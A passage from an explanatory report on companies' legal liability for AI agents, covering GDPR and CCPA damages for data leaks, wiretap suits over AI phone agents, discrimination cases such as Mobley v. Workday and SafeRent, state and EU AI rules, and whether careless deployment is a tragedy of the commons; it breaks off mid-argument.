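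A 2025 case was closer to a leak that an AI agent might cause. A bank disclosed a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone else, and he felt humiliated and feared losing out to competitors, according to heise online's *Job application data breach*. The court held that such feelings can count as damage if he proves that he had them and that the disclosure caused them. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR* adds that the amount of compensation can't depend on how serious the company's fault was. A landlord that ignored ten warnings about its agent therefore owes each tenant no more than a landlord that made a single understandable mistake would owe for the same harm, and any punishment has to come from regulators' fines.

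The court addressed this question again in March 2026, in a dispute over a data access request. CMS's *CJEU on the GDPR* summarises the ruling as confirming that loss of control over personal data can be damage even without proof of misuse. The Fourth Circuit took almost the opposite position on the two people whose licence numbers only the hackers had.

National courts still have to decide who has lost control of their data and how much compensation they should get. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated loss of control as damage in a case about music streaming users whose data had appeared on the dark web. In March 2026 a regional appeal court took a narrower view in a case about unwanted marketing. According to Freshfields' *Following CJEU guidance on Article 82 GDPR, German court rejects claim*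 (2026), the court considered that people do not lose control of data that was already public or that nobody could realistically misuse. Allnutt and Becker (2026) reviewed decisions across Europe and found rulings both for and against claimants.

Awards are usually small. In 2024 the German Federal Court suggested about €100 for people whose details strangers had collected from Facebook. The first court to hear the job applicant's case awarded him €1,000, but an appeal court overturned the award before the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2025 the EU's General Court, applying a parallel law for EU institutions, ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose IP address had been sent to the US without proper safeguards.

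If all 20,000 tenants claimed and proved their damage, the letting company would owe them €2 million at €100 each. If only 400 did, it would owe €40,000. Few people will hire a lawyer to recover €100, so the total depends heavily on whether victims can claim together, and the rules on that differ by country.

### Misaddressed pensions and the UK Supreme Court

The UK's current position depends on a case brought by 432 police officers whose pension statements went to old addresses in 2019. The statements contained dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salary details. The High Court struck out all but 14 of the claims because the other officers could not show an arguable case that somebody had opened the envelope and read the contents.

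The Court of Appeal revived the officers' claims in *Farley and others v Paymaster trading as Equiniti* (2025). It held that the officers could allege an infringement without proving that anyone had read the statements, and that compensation has no threshold of seriousness. Each officer still has to prove damage, and a fear of misuse counts only if it was reasonable. By the same logic, if the letting company's agent emailed rent statements to out-of-date addresses, tenants could have a claim without finding out whether anyone had opened them.

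The pension scheme's administrator appealed, and the UK Supreme Court heard *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* on 7 and 8 October 2026. The court hadn't given judgment by late November, so the Court of Appeal's ruling stands for now. The officers haven't yet won any compensation, and their claims are still at an early stage.

The administrator argues that trivial breaches should attract no compensation, according to Law360's *Equiniti Says Police Data Claims Too Trivial To Merit Damages*. Harris-Davison (2026), in *Businesses could face flood of 'trivial' compensation claims over GDPR worries*, reports the concern that companies would face a mass of small claims if the officers win. The concern is reasonable, because defending a £100 claim could easily cost a company more than paying it. But a threshold for compensation would apply to each victim separately,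 so if a leak did £50 of harm to each of 20,000 tenants, the company might pay for none of the £1 million total.

Loss of control over personal data, without distress or reasonable fear, is a weaker basis for a claim in the UK than in the EU. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused compensation for it where nobody had shown actual harm, as Legal Futures' *The future of data protection claims after Farley* points out. That case concerned an older data protection act, so it may not settle claims under the current one.

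### Fixed sums in California

California avoids the problem of valuing fear by setting a range of damages in law. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, victims of certain breaches can claim these statutory damages without proving loss. Since January 2025 the range has been $107 to $799 per consumer per incident, according to *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025). The state adjusts it for inflation every two years, so it should rise in January 2027. Anyone whose actual loss is larger can claim that instead.

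Suppose the letting company's 20,000 tenants all lived in California, and a single leak exposed their social security numbers.

| Outcome | Each tenant receives | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| US federal court finds no standing | Nothing | Nothing |
| European court awards €100 for loss of control | €100 | €2 million |
| Californian minimum | $107 | $2.14 million |
| Californian maximum | $799 | $15.98 million |

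The judge sets the amount within the range. The current text of the law, reproduced on FindLaw, lists factors such as how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and what the company can afford. Unlike in the EU, a landlord that ignored warnings could therefore pay more than seven times as much per tenant as one that made an honest mistake.

The first limit is that the law usually doesn't cover a company whose annual revenue is $26.625 million or less. A landlord that collects $2,000 a month from each of 20,000 tenants takes in $480 million a year, so it is covered. A manager that runs the same flats for a 5% commission earns $24 million and could fall outside the law, even though it holds exactly the same files.

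It also covers only some data. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) lists a name combined with a social security number, a driver's licence or passport number, medical or health insurance information, biometric data, or an account number together with any code needed to use it. It also lists an email address with its password, but excludes properly encrypted data. The list doesn't include Sarah's address or the names, phone numbers and repair details that made up much of the Sears database. But a transcript in which a tenant mentions her cancer treatment might count as medical information.

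The California Privacy Protection Agency's *A Mini-Guide to Making Sense of Personal Information* (2026) says that the act may not cover banking data or medical records that federal laws already protect. The banking exemption doesn't remove the right to damages after a breach, so a bank whose agent leaks account details can still be sued for them. A hospital has more protection from the act, but California has a separate law on medical confidentiality.

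The victim must also show that the leak resulted from the company's failure to maintain reasonable security, which is close to proving negligence. A company that had limited its agent to the logged-in tenant's file would have a good defence.

A victim who wants statutory damages must give the company 30 days' written notice. If the company actually cures the violation in that time and promises in writing not to repeat it, the victim can no longer claim statutory damages. But a breach is hard to cure. The law states that improving security afterward doesn't count as a cure, and a company probably couldn't retrieve 20,000 social security numbers from a thief. Victims who claim only for actual financial loss don't have to give notice.

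Victims with a right to a fixed sum still need standing to sue in federal court. The statute in Ramirez also provided a fixed sum, but the 6,332 class members who hadn't shown a concrete harm couldn't recover it. If the letting company's case ends up in federal court and the tenants can't show a concrete harm either, the court can't award them even the $107, and they would have to try a state court.

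### Suing over the recording itself

Some customers have sued over AI phone agents without alleging that anything leaked. They argue that a vendor whose software listens to a call is an eavesdropper. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967 over concerns about telephone wiretapping, forbids outsiders to intercept a conversation in transit without consent and forbids anyone to record a confidential conversation unless everyone on the call agrees. A victim can claim $5,000 per violation without proving a loss.

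Nobody can eavesdrop on their own conversation, so these cases usually depend on whether the vendor counts as an outsider. Under the "extension" test, a vendor that only records for its client is like a tape recorder the client uses, so it is not an outsider. Under the "capability" test, the vendor is an outsider if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, such as training its models.

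Eliza Taylor rang a Domino's in California to order a pizza and gave her name, address and card details to what she thought was an employee. She alleges that the call went through ConverseNow, a vendor of AI ordering agents, which recorded it and used such calls to improve its products. In August 2025 a federal judge applied the capability test and let her case proceed, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. ConverseNow had argued that nobody expects privacy when ordering pizza, which the judge called "flippant", given the card details. ConverseNow had also advertised on its website that its system learned from millions of live conversations a month, which made it hard to argue that the company merely recorded calls.

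Three months later, another federal court in California reached the same result in *Valencia v. Invoca*, about software that analyses calls to companies' support lines. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) reports that the court asked only whether Invoca could use the calls for itself, but also found it sufficient to allege that Invoca actually did so. Neither case therefore shows what would happen to a vendor that could use the calls but never has.

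Megan Lisota lost on similar facts in Illinois. She had called her dentist about appointments, and RingCentral's phone system used AI to transcribe, summarise and analyse the calls. She sued RingCentral and Heartland Dental, which ran services for the clinic. She relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held in January 2026 that RingCentral sold an AI-powered phone system and couldn't provide it without listening to the calls. The court also held that using the calls to improve RingCentral's algorithms was at least incidental to that service.

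Lisota tried again in February, arguing that the AI tools were optional extras rather than part of the phone service (LawSnap, *Is Your AI Phone System Wiretapping Your Customers?*). The judge dismissed the case for good on 24 July (Becker's, *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*).

Learning from customers' calls helped to make ConverseNow an outsider under California's law, but it was part of RingCentral's ordinary business under the federal law. Farley and Saladrigas expect future claims to cluster in states with laws like California's. In the Californian rulings, both judges had to assume that the customers' allegations were true, and they decided only that the cases could continue.

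Lisota lost, but she got further than many victims of data breaches. The judge found that she had standing because secret listening closely resembles a traditional invasion of privacy, even though, as far as anyone knows, no criminal ever obtained her calls. The two Elephant customers whose licence numbers hackers had stolen couldn't establish standing, because American courts compare each injury with wrongs the law has long recognised, and the law recognised eavesdropping as a wrong long before the loss of a database.

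Companies object that these suits punish routine processing. The defence firm Baker Donelson complains in *AI and Privacy on a Legal Collision Course* of high awards for "mere technical non-compliance" without actual injury. The amounts do look out of proportion. If the letting company's vendor unlawfully recorded one call from each of 20,000 Californian tenants, the claim would be worth $100 million at $5,000 a violation. That is more than six times the maximum for leaking all their social security numbers, even though the recordings might never have left the vendor's server.

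The objection is stronger against the size of the award than against the duty itself. Taylor didn't know that a vendor was taking her call or that it would keep her words for its own use, and she could have been told both in one sentence at the start. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to announce both the recording and the AI, and either to stop vendors from reusing calls or to disclose that a third party runs the agent. These steps cost little, and a company that won't take them has little reason to complain that it was held liable on a technicality. The capability test is harder to defend where the vendor has promised not to reuse calls and kept that promise, because the customer is then in much the same position as if the landlord had recorded the call itself.

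## How discrimination law applies to an agent's decisions

If an agent turns an applicant away because of her race or disability, any court will recognise the loss of a flat or a job as an injury, an advantage most victims of leaks don't have. Her difficulty is proving why the agent refused her. In American law, she usually has to prove intent for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact.

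### Proving intent

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) sets out the usual American test for disparate treatment. The applicant must show that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified and was rejected. She must also point to circumstances that suggest discrimination, such as better treatment of similar people outside the group. The company can then give a nondiscriminatory reason, which she must discredit.

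Intentional discrimination is much easier to prove when there is a written instruction. If the letting company had told its agent to ask wheelchair users for a larger deposit, the applicant would need little other evidence. If nobody wrote such a rule, she has to show that the company meant to discriminate. Lin followed an appeal court ruling that it isn't enough for a company to know that its practice will hurt one group more.

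The intent test fits language models badly. A model may mark an applicant down because she writes in African American English, but the law doesn't treat software as having intentions, and the people who installed it may not have known it would do this. American courts haven't settled whether such a case counts as disparate treatment. A company that found the pattern in its own tests and kept the agent running would be in a weaker position, though on Lin's reading even that knowledge might not prove intent.

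### Measuring the effect of a rule

In a disparate impact claim, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The company must then justify the practice. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would have served the same purpose.

Suppose the letting company's agent passes 300 of 600 white applicants and 120 of 400 Black applicants. The pass rates are 50% and 30%, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of a disparity. A court hearing a housing case doesn't have to follow the rule.

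The ratio alone can't rule out chance. If race made no difference, both groups would be expected to pass at the overall rate of 42%, and the gap between groups of these sizes would have a standard error of √(0.42 × 0.58 × (1/600 + 1/400)), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 20-point gap is about 6.3 standard errors. American courts usually start to take a gap seriously at two or three standard errors, and one this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries.

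The two measures can give different results. If the agent had assessed only ten people from each group and passed five from one and three from the other, the ratio of pass rates would still be 0.6, but the gap would be less than one standard error. If it had assessed 100,000 from each group and passed 50% and 49%, the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors, but the ratio would be 0.98. Agents handle enough people to make trivial differences statistically significant, so a court should also consider the size of the gap.

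A large, statistically significant gap doesn't prove that the agent's criteria caused it. The same totals could arise if there were two buildings and one group applied more often to the one with more competition.

| Building | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| North, less competitive | 270 of 450 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| South, more competitive | 30 of 150 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
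| Total | 300 of 600 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

Here the agent passes the same share of both groups in each building, and the whole gap comes from where people applied. That might defeat a challenge to the company's criteria, but a court should still ask why three-quarters of the Black applicants chose the more competitive building. If the agent had recommended that building to them, the recommendation would be the practice to challenge.

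The totals also don't show who the victims were. At a 50% pass rate, 200 Black applicants would have passed instead of 120, but these figures don't show which 80 of the 280 rejected applicants would have passed.

Now suppose there is only one building and the gap comes from a rule that income must be three times the rent. The company might justify the rule by showing that tenants who satisfy it fall behind on rent less often. The applicant could reply that the company should also accept people who have paid a similar rent on time for two years. If 300 white applicants and 180 Black applicants qualified under that policy, the ratio would rise to 0.9. If arrears also stayed the same, the company would have little reason to keep the old rule.

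In US employment cases about race or sex discrimination, the employer must prove that the challenged practice is job-related and necessary for the business. In age cases, it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if another policy would have excluded fewer older people.

Software should make it easier to find better alternatives to a rule, because a company can test 50 versions on last year's applicants in an afternoon. Rejected applicants can run the same tests only if they get the data, and access to that data has become one of the main disputes in the best-known American case.

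### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through software vendor Workday's hiring platform, and that every employer rejected him. One of the jobs asked for the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m.

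In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* In July 2024, she allowed the disparate impact claims over race, age and disability to proceed. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended to discriminate.

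Workday argued that employment discrimination laws didn't cover a software vendor. Judge Lin noted that those laws define an employer to include its agents, and held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional task such as rejecting candidates. She gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination because they wouldn't know about it, so nobody would be liable for it unless the laws covered the vendor.

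Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. By this reasoning, a vendor's risk of liability grows as its product decides more. A chatbot that applies an employer's fixed list of required licences resembles the spreadsheet, while one that interviews and ranks candidates resembles Workday's software as Mobley describes it.

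A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. If applicants like Mobley normally had a 5% chance of passing each screening, and the results were independent, he would have a 0.6% chance of failing all 100. With a 2% chance of passing each one, that rises to 13%. The results probably weren't independent, since he was presumably sending similar CVs. Lin only had to decide whether discrimination was a plausible explanation.

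In May 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age discrimination claim against Workday. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI had not recommended. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone. But one of its features rates how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin thought a "low" rating could count as a refusal to recommend.

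Workday also said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that a company can't avoid notifying people because it allegedly discriminated against so many of them. Applicants could join without showing that they were qualified for the jobs, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, but their qualifications could affect what they recover.

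The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) stresses that the bar for suing as a group is low at this stage. Workday can ask the court to break up the group after both sides have exchanged evidence. Far fewer people joined by the 7 March 2026 deadline than Workday had feared. Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) put the number of plaintiffs in the thousands that April.

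Those claims depend on whether the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, sue over disparate impact. Lin ruled on 6 March 2026 that it does (HR Dive, 2026). She agreed with a 2017 decision from the same district and found the view of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) persuasive. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Heather Bussing, who writes about employment law, calls Workday's arguments "sketchy". That seems too harsh, because two federal appeal courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have ruled as full benches that applicants cannot bring these claims.

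On 22 June, Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, even though some plaintiffs live elsewhere. They had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. HR Dive reports that she revived the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma. This plaintiff alleges that the software can infer illness from medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, which would make these proxies for disability.

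Workday asked for permission to appeal the age ruling immediately. Lin refused in early July, reasoning that an appeal wouldn't end the case sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs may therefore spend years on a claim that the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court, could later rule the law doesn't allow.

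No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far cover which claims can continue and who may join them. Workday says that the claims are false, that its customers control their own hiring, and that its tools assess only qualifications.

### Keeping bias tests secret

Workday also says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. Mobley's side asked for the test data, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday hadn't lost the privilege by telling the public that the tests existed.

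According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, the plaintiffs had objected that putting a lawyer in charge of a data file doesn't turn technical work into legal advice. There is a respectable argument for the ruling, since companies might not look for bias at all if every bad result could become evidence against them. But the ruling also lets a vendor advertise its testing while withholding the results from the people best placed to challenge them. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend putting lawyers in charge of bias tests.

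Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that the contracts give employers ownership of that data and that Workday has no right to obtain it on demand. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Without outcomes for a large number of applicants, the plaintiffs can't do the calculation from the letting example, so Beeler encouraged the parties to work out a solution. She ordered Workday to produce official reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its hiring.

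### SafeRent's rental scores

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, who both used housing vouchers in Massachusetts, sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent in 2022. SafeRent gave landlords a score for each applicant, based partly on credit history. Their *Amended Complaint* (2022) alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants got disproportionately low scores, partly because the credit history consisted mainly of debts unrelated to renting.

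*Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Cohen Milstein, cites median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Those figures make a disparity in SafeRent's own scores likely but don't measure it.

The plaintiffs' best argument was that landlords could not justify using a credit score that ignores the voucher, because it overstates their risk. On average, a public housing authority pays more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. If the rent is $2,000, the landlord depends on the tenant for at most about $540. A less harmful alternative would be to compare the tenant's share with her income or check whether she has paid rent on time before.

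SafeRent (2023) argued that the plaintiffs hadn't alleged a significant disparity and that the Fair Housing Act didn't cover vendors that make no housing decisions. Insurance Journal's *Suit Claiming Racial, Income Bias in Rental Algorithm Settled for $2.2 Million* (2024) reports that the company said landlords decided whom to accept. In July 2023, Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims continue. The plaintiffs had alleged that landlords relied solely on SafeRent's score. If so, the score determined whom the landlords accepted.

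SafeRent settled for $2.275 million, with up to $1.175 million for rejected applicants and the rest for lawyers' fees and other costs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. For five years, SafeRent must not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers. Landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. If SafeRent wants to use a new score after that, an independent body that the plaintiffs accept must first validate it, according to Cohen Milstein's *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024).

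Kelley approved these terms on 20 November 2024. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) states that the settlement isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and SafeRent maintains that its scores are lawful. As with Harbor Group and PERQ, the applicants got the software changed without a ruling on whether it had broken the law.

The settlement suggests an inexpensive precaution for the letting company. If its agent merely passes on a vendor's score, the company should find out what the score leaves out and whether staff ever depart from it, because a landlord that always follows the score can't easily claim that it makes its own decisions.

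### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government supported both lawsuits in their early stages. The Justice Department and the housing department filed a statement in the SafeRent case in January 2023, and the EEOC backed Mobley, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritizing disparate impact cases. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* calls the legal landscape since then "fractured".

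The EEOC closed its pending disparate impact complaints in September 2025. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development moved to withdraw its own.

A president can't repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it for age discrimination at work in 2005 and for housing in 2015. Applicants can still bring these claims themselves, but they have lost a public agency that could investigate for free, demand a company's records and take on cases too small to interest a law firm.

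The main argument against disparate impact is that it pushes companies to discriminate in the other direction. The letting company could raise its ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 by passing 40 more Black applicants, and the easiest way would be to give Black applicants a lower income threshold, which would be disparate treatment of everyone else. The city of New Haven, for example, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones and it feared a disparate impact claim. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that this was racial discrimination. Critics also consider it unfair to hold a company responsible for differences in income or credit that it did nothing to create.

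Supporters can answer that the law doesn't require equal pass rates. Whatever its ratio of pass rates, a company wins if it has a good reason for its rule and nobody can suggest a better rule. The letting company could also have raised its ratio by accepting a record of paying rent from applicants of every race.

AI agents strengthen the case for disparate impact liability. When a clerk turned people away because of their race, an applicant could at least investigate the clerk's motives. A program that learns from past decisions can produce the same pattern without anyone intending it, and Mobley's intent claims against Workday failed before he had seen any of its internal documents. Without disparate impact liability, a company could lower its legal risk by not checking what its agent does. The objection about quotas is a good reason not to treat the four-fifths rule as a target, but a poor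 reason to ignore a decision rule that excludes people and serves no purpose.

### What the states require

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government, but federal attempts to override state AI laws could change that.

| State | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Notice of certain automated decisions, reasons for a refusal, and a chance to correct data and ask for human review | 1 January 2027 |
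| California, employment | Discrimination law covers automated hiring tools, and employers must keep their data for four years | 1 October 2025 |
| California, privacy | Notice, an explanation and in some cases an opt-out when software makes important decisions | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Employers must not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell people they are using AI | 1 January 2026 |
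| New Jersey | Disparate impact rules for housing, jobs, lending and other services, including automated decisions | December 2025 |
| Texas | Ban on using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully | 1 January 2026 |

Colorado retreated the furthest from regulating AI discrimination. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. The legislature postponed the Act to the end of June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law gives a rejected rental applicant more information about what happened, but does not put a general duty on the landlord to look for bias. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

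California's employment rules treat a company's bias testing, or lack of it, as relevant to whether it discriminated. This could weaken the secrecy that Workday won, because a company that wants credit for its tests would probably have to show the results. Courts don't usually let anyone rely on a document while withholding it from the other side.

The privacy rules cover housing, loans and healthcare as well as hiring, but only where software replaces or nearly replaces human judgment. A decision can fall outside the rules if a member of staff understands the agent's output, considers other relevant information and has the power to overrule it.

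Illinois specifically forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. An employer there would clearly risk breaking this law if it screened employees with the program in the earlier example, which screened tenants and learned to refuse everyone from the south of the city.

In New Jersey, the letting company's ratio of 0.6 could begin a disparate impact claim. But under Texas's AI law, a disparity isn't enough by itself to show intent, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A rejected tenant in Texas could still sue under the federal Fair Housing Act.

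### Equality law, data protection and the AI Act in the EU

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. Protection depends on the trait and the setting. EU directives forbid race discrimination in both employment and housing, but their rules on disability and age cover only work. If a landlord's AI agent turns away a wheelchair user, that person therefore has to rely on national law.

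European claimants need only establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the company must then prove that it didn't discriminate. They don't have to prove a bad motive, so a company could be liable for direct discrimination if its model marked people down for having Romani names, even if nobody at the company had noticed.

A company's refusal to disclose information can also count against it. Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin, applied twice for a job at a German firm, which never interviewed her or told her why. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to find out who got the job, but that a refusal to disclose anything could help establish a presumption of discrimination. An employer that refused to explain what its screening software did might face the same inference.

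Article 22 of the GDPR adds a right that applies whether or not a decision is discriminatory. A company generally can't make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person by automated means alone, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A clerk who clicks "confirm" on every refusal probably wouldn't count as human intervention.

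In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. SafeRent's argument that the landlord has the last word would therefore be weak in the EU. (The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Companies there can automate most such decisions if they offer a human review, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data.)

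The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about how an automated decision works. After an Austrian phone company used an automated credit check to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract, the Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a mathematical formula isn't an adequate explanation. The company must explain how it used her data in terms she can follow, which it could do by saying what change would have produced a different result. If it claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she can see. Telling a rejected tenant that she would have been accepted if her income had been €200 a month higher is much more useful than giving her a score of 58, and it reveals the rule she might want to challenge.

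The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before anyone complains. It classifies software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs and tell people that it is being used to make decisions about them. The Act doesn't list letting flats as high-risk, but an agent that judges whether applicants can afford the rent might count as assessing creditworthiness.

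These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. This right covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help, which often fall outside Article 22. Because it depends on the high-risk category, it probably won't take effect in practice until December 2027 either. The duty to tell people that they're talking to an AI system, unless it's obvious, has applied since August 2026.

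## Is careless deployment a tragedy of the commons?

Companies already have to pay for some leaks and unfair refusals, yet they keep deploying customer-facing agents with faults that a simple test would have found. One explanation is that the company keeps the savings from being careless, while most of the damage falls on other people. Several writers on privacy have called this kind of problem a tragedy of the commons. Whether the comparison holds affects the choice of remedy, because companies have a reason to accept a rule that protects something they all need, but a reason to fight one that protects only their customers.

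### From the pasture to personal data

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the tragedy of the commons famous in 1968, borrowing the idea from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, Hardin imagines a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps the whole gain, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage to the grass, so the cow's owner bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

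*Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, gives an example with 100 people. Driving is worth 10 to the driver but does 100 of damage, which everyone shares equally. Walking is worth 1 and does no damage. Since each driver bears only 1 of the damage from their own driving, everybody drives. Each person then gains 10 and loses 100, so they would all have been better off walking.

Fairfield and Engel (2015), in *Privacy as a Public Good*, applied this reasoning to personal data. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. People who are careless with their data also expose others, as when Sarah Evans tells the letting company's agent about her guarantor's divorce. If everyone considers only their own interests, society ends up with too little privacy, even if everyone values it equally.

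Fairfield and Engel wrote about individuals. Hirsch (2016), in *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, replied that companies face a tragedy too. Digital businesses need people to trust them with data. A company that abuses this trust keeps all the profit, but the loss of trust hurts every company that depends on it. Hirsch compares trust to a fishery, which recovers from moderate fishing but can collapse if overfished. *Managing the Ambient Trust Commons* makes a similar argument about online firms that need consumers' trust but make money by exploiting it.

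In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) prefers to compare the harm from personal data to factory pollution. He argues that the most neglected harm falls on the public rather than on the people whose data it is, as when political groups used Facebook's data to spread false advertisements. People who trade their data for a free service have no reason to consider that harm, so better contracts won't reduce it. Lawsuits work poorly, as they did against industrial pollution, because by the time anyone is hurt, it's hard to prove who caused the harm.

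The phrase "agentic tragedy of the commons" appears in *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023), a blog post by the think tank FAI about hypothetical malicious bots, such as one that a jilted lover sends to terrorise an ex. Deliberate abuse by a few people can be explained without a theory of shared resources. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a problem closer to ordinary business in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government. They warn that when the agents of different organisations deal with each other, failures can emerge that are beyond the controls of any single organisation.

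### What a company saves by skipping a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs the letting company £60,000 a year and prevents an expected loss of £100,000. Of that loss, £20,000 would fall on the company, through lost business and staff time, and £80,000 on tenants and guarantors. The safeguard is worth having overall, but the company would be spending £60,000 to save itself £20,000, so it skips the safeguard and comes out £40,000 ahead. Tenants and guarantors are £80,000 worse off, which makes a net waste of £40,000. If ten companies do the same, the total waste is £400,000.

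The law can change this by making the company pay for the harm to others. If the company expects to pay with probability p, carelessness costs it 20 + 80p. It takes care once that cost reaches 60, so p must be at least one half. A right to sue may not be enough. If half of all leaks come to light and victims recover their losses in half of those cases, p is only a quarter. Carelessness then costs 40, so the company still skips the safeguard.

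Cheaper safeguards need much less legal pressure. One that cost 30 and prevented the same loss would require p to be only one eighth.

Many of the leaks described earlier don't fit this model well, because the missing safeguard would have cost almost nothing. Testing whether a recovery tool rejects an unknown email address, or putting a password on a database of transcripts, would probably have saved the company more than it cost. Those companies seem to have been inattentive rather than calculating. Liability may still help by giving managers a reason to pay attention. The model better describes expensive safeguards, such as limiting what an agent can read and paying staff to answer the questions it can no longer handle.

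### Four problems that look alike

Careless deployment is not a tragedy of the commons in this model, because an eleventh careless company would harm its own customers without making the other ten companies worse off.

In *What IS a Tragedy of the Commons?*, Hsu (2005) complained that legal scholars had applied the phrase to telemarketing, pavement vending and the neglect of presidential papers, though nobody had formally defined it. Hsu defines it as a situation in which the users of a resource harm one another, each person's use leaves less for the rest, and the group ends up worse off than if its members had cooperated. A rule that restrains the users can then make all of them better off. When the harm falls on outsiders, a rule generally can't make everyone better off, because somebody has to give up a benefit.

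To see the difference, suppose the 80 of outside harm from each careless company falls on the other nine companies instead of on customers.

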